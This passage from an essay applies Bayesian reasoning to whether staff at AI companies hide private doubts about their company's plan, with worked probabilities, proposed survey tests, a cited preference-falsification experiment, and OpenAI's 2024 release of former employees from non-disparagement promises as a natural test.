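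Erosion, if it happens at these companies, would weaken the second step further. Suppose that years of defending the plan turn half of the doubters into sincere believers, whether or not the plan is sound. Then 80 per cent of staff would trust a sound plan and 70 per cent would trust an unsound one. Learning for certain that an engineer privately trusts the plan would raise the probability that it is sound from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without erosion. Learning that an engineer still doubts the plan would be as informative as before, since 30 per cent of staff would doubt an unsound plan and 20 per cent a sound one, the same ratio of 1.5.

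### Whether the suspicion can be wrong

Someone who believes that staff hide their doubts can treat an employee's warning as honest and a reassurance as a sign of fear. Nothing an employee says could then count against the belief, so critics can fairly call this reasoning unfalsifiable.

Bayes' rule doesn't allow an outsider's suspicion to rise after both a warning and a reassurance. In the first example, a warning raises the probability that the speaker doubts the plan from 50 to 86 per cent, so a reassurance must lower it, in this case to 42. The average of the two results, weighted by how often the outsider hears each answer, must equal the 50 per cent he started with. Discounting a reassurance therefore means lowering his suspicion only a little.

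The objection still applies to someone who keeps adjusting the rates. The example assumes that 70 per cent of doubters reassure the public. If the outsider raises this to 94 per cent whenever he hears a reassurance he dislikes, the ratio drops to 1.01, and nothing staff say will change his mind. To avoid this, he has to choose a rate beforehand and defend it with evidence other than the statements he is trying to interpret. Likewise, people who dismiss every warning as marketing should be able to describe a warning they would accept as sincere. One from a critic who gives up her equity seems a reasonable candidate.

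The belief that falsification is common can also be tested. If it is true, the earlier survey design, with 200 named and 200 untraceable answers, should show a much larger share calling the plan sound among the named answers than among the untraceable ones. If the two shares differed by only 4 points, that result would be more than 100 times as likely if the true gap were 3 points as if it were 20. A believer could reply that erosion had already removed the private doubts, but that is a different claim, and supporting it would require surveys that follow the same people over time.

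If staff are hiding their views, they should speak differently when the pressure on them changes. In an experiment by the economist Stefano Fiorin, participants could earn a bonus by authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation, and fewer accepted if they expected the surveyor to see their choice. The difference disappeared when participants came to think that Donald Trump was more popular. A laboratory could try something similar by telling a random half of its staff how many colleagues had anonymously expressed doubts about its plan. Suppose the number was higher than they had expected and they believed it. If they still praised the plan as often as the other half did, fear of standing out would be a poor explanation for their praise.

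OpenAI accidentally ran a rough version of this test in 2024, when it released most of its former employees from their promises not to criticise it. If many of them had been hiding doubts because of those promises, noticeably more should have criticised the company's strategy in the following year than in the year before. A researcher could count the critics using public posts and interviews. If the number did not rise, that would be evidence that most had few hidden doubts, or that something other than the promises was keeping them quiet.
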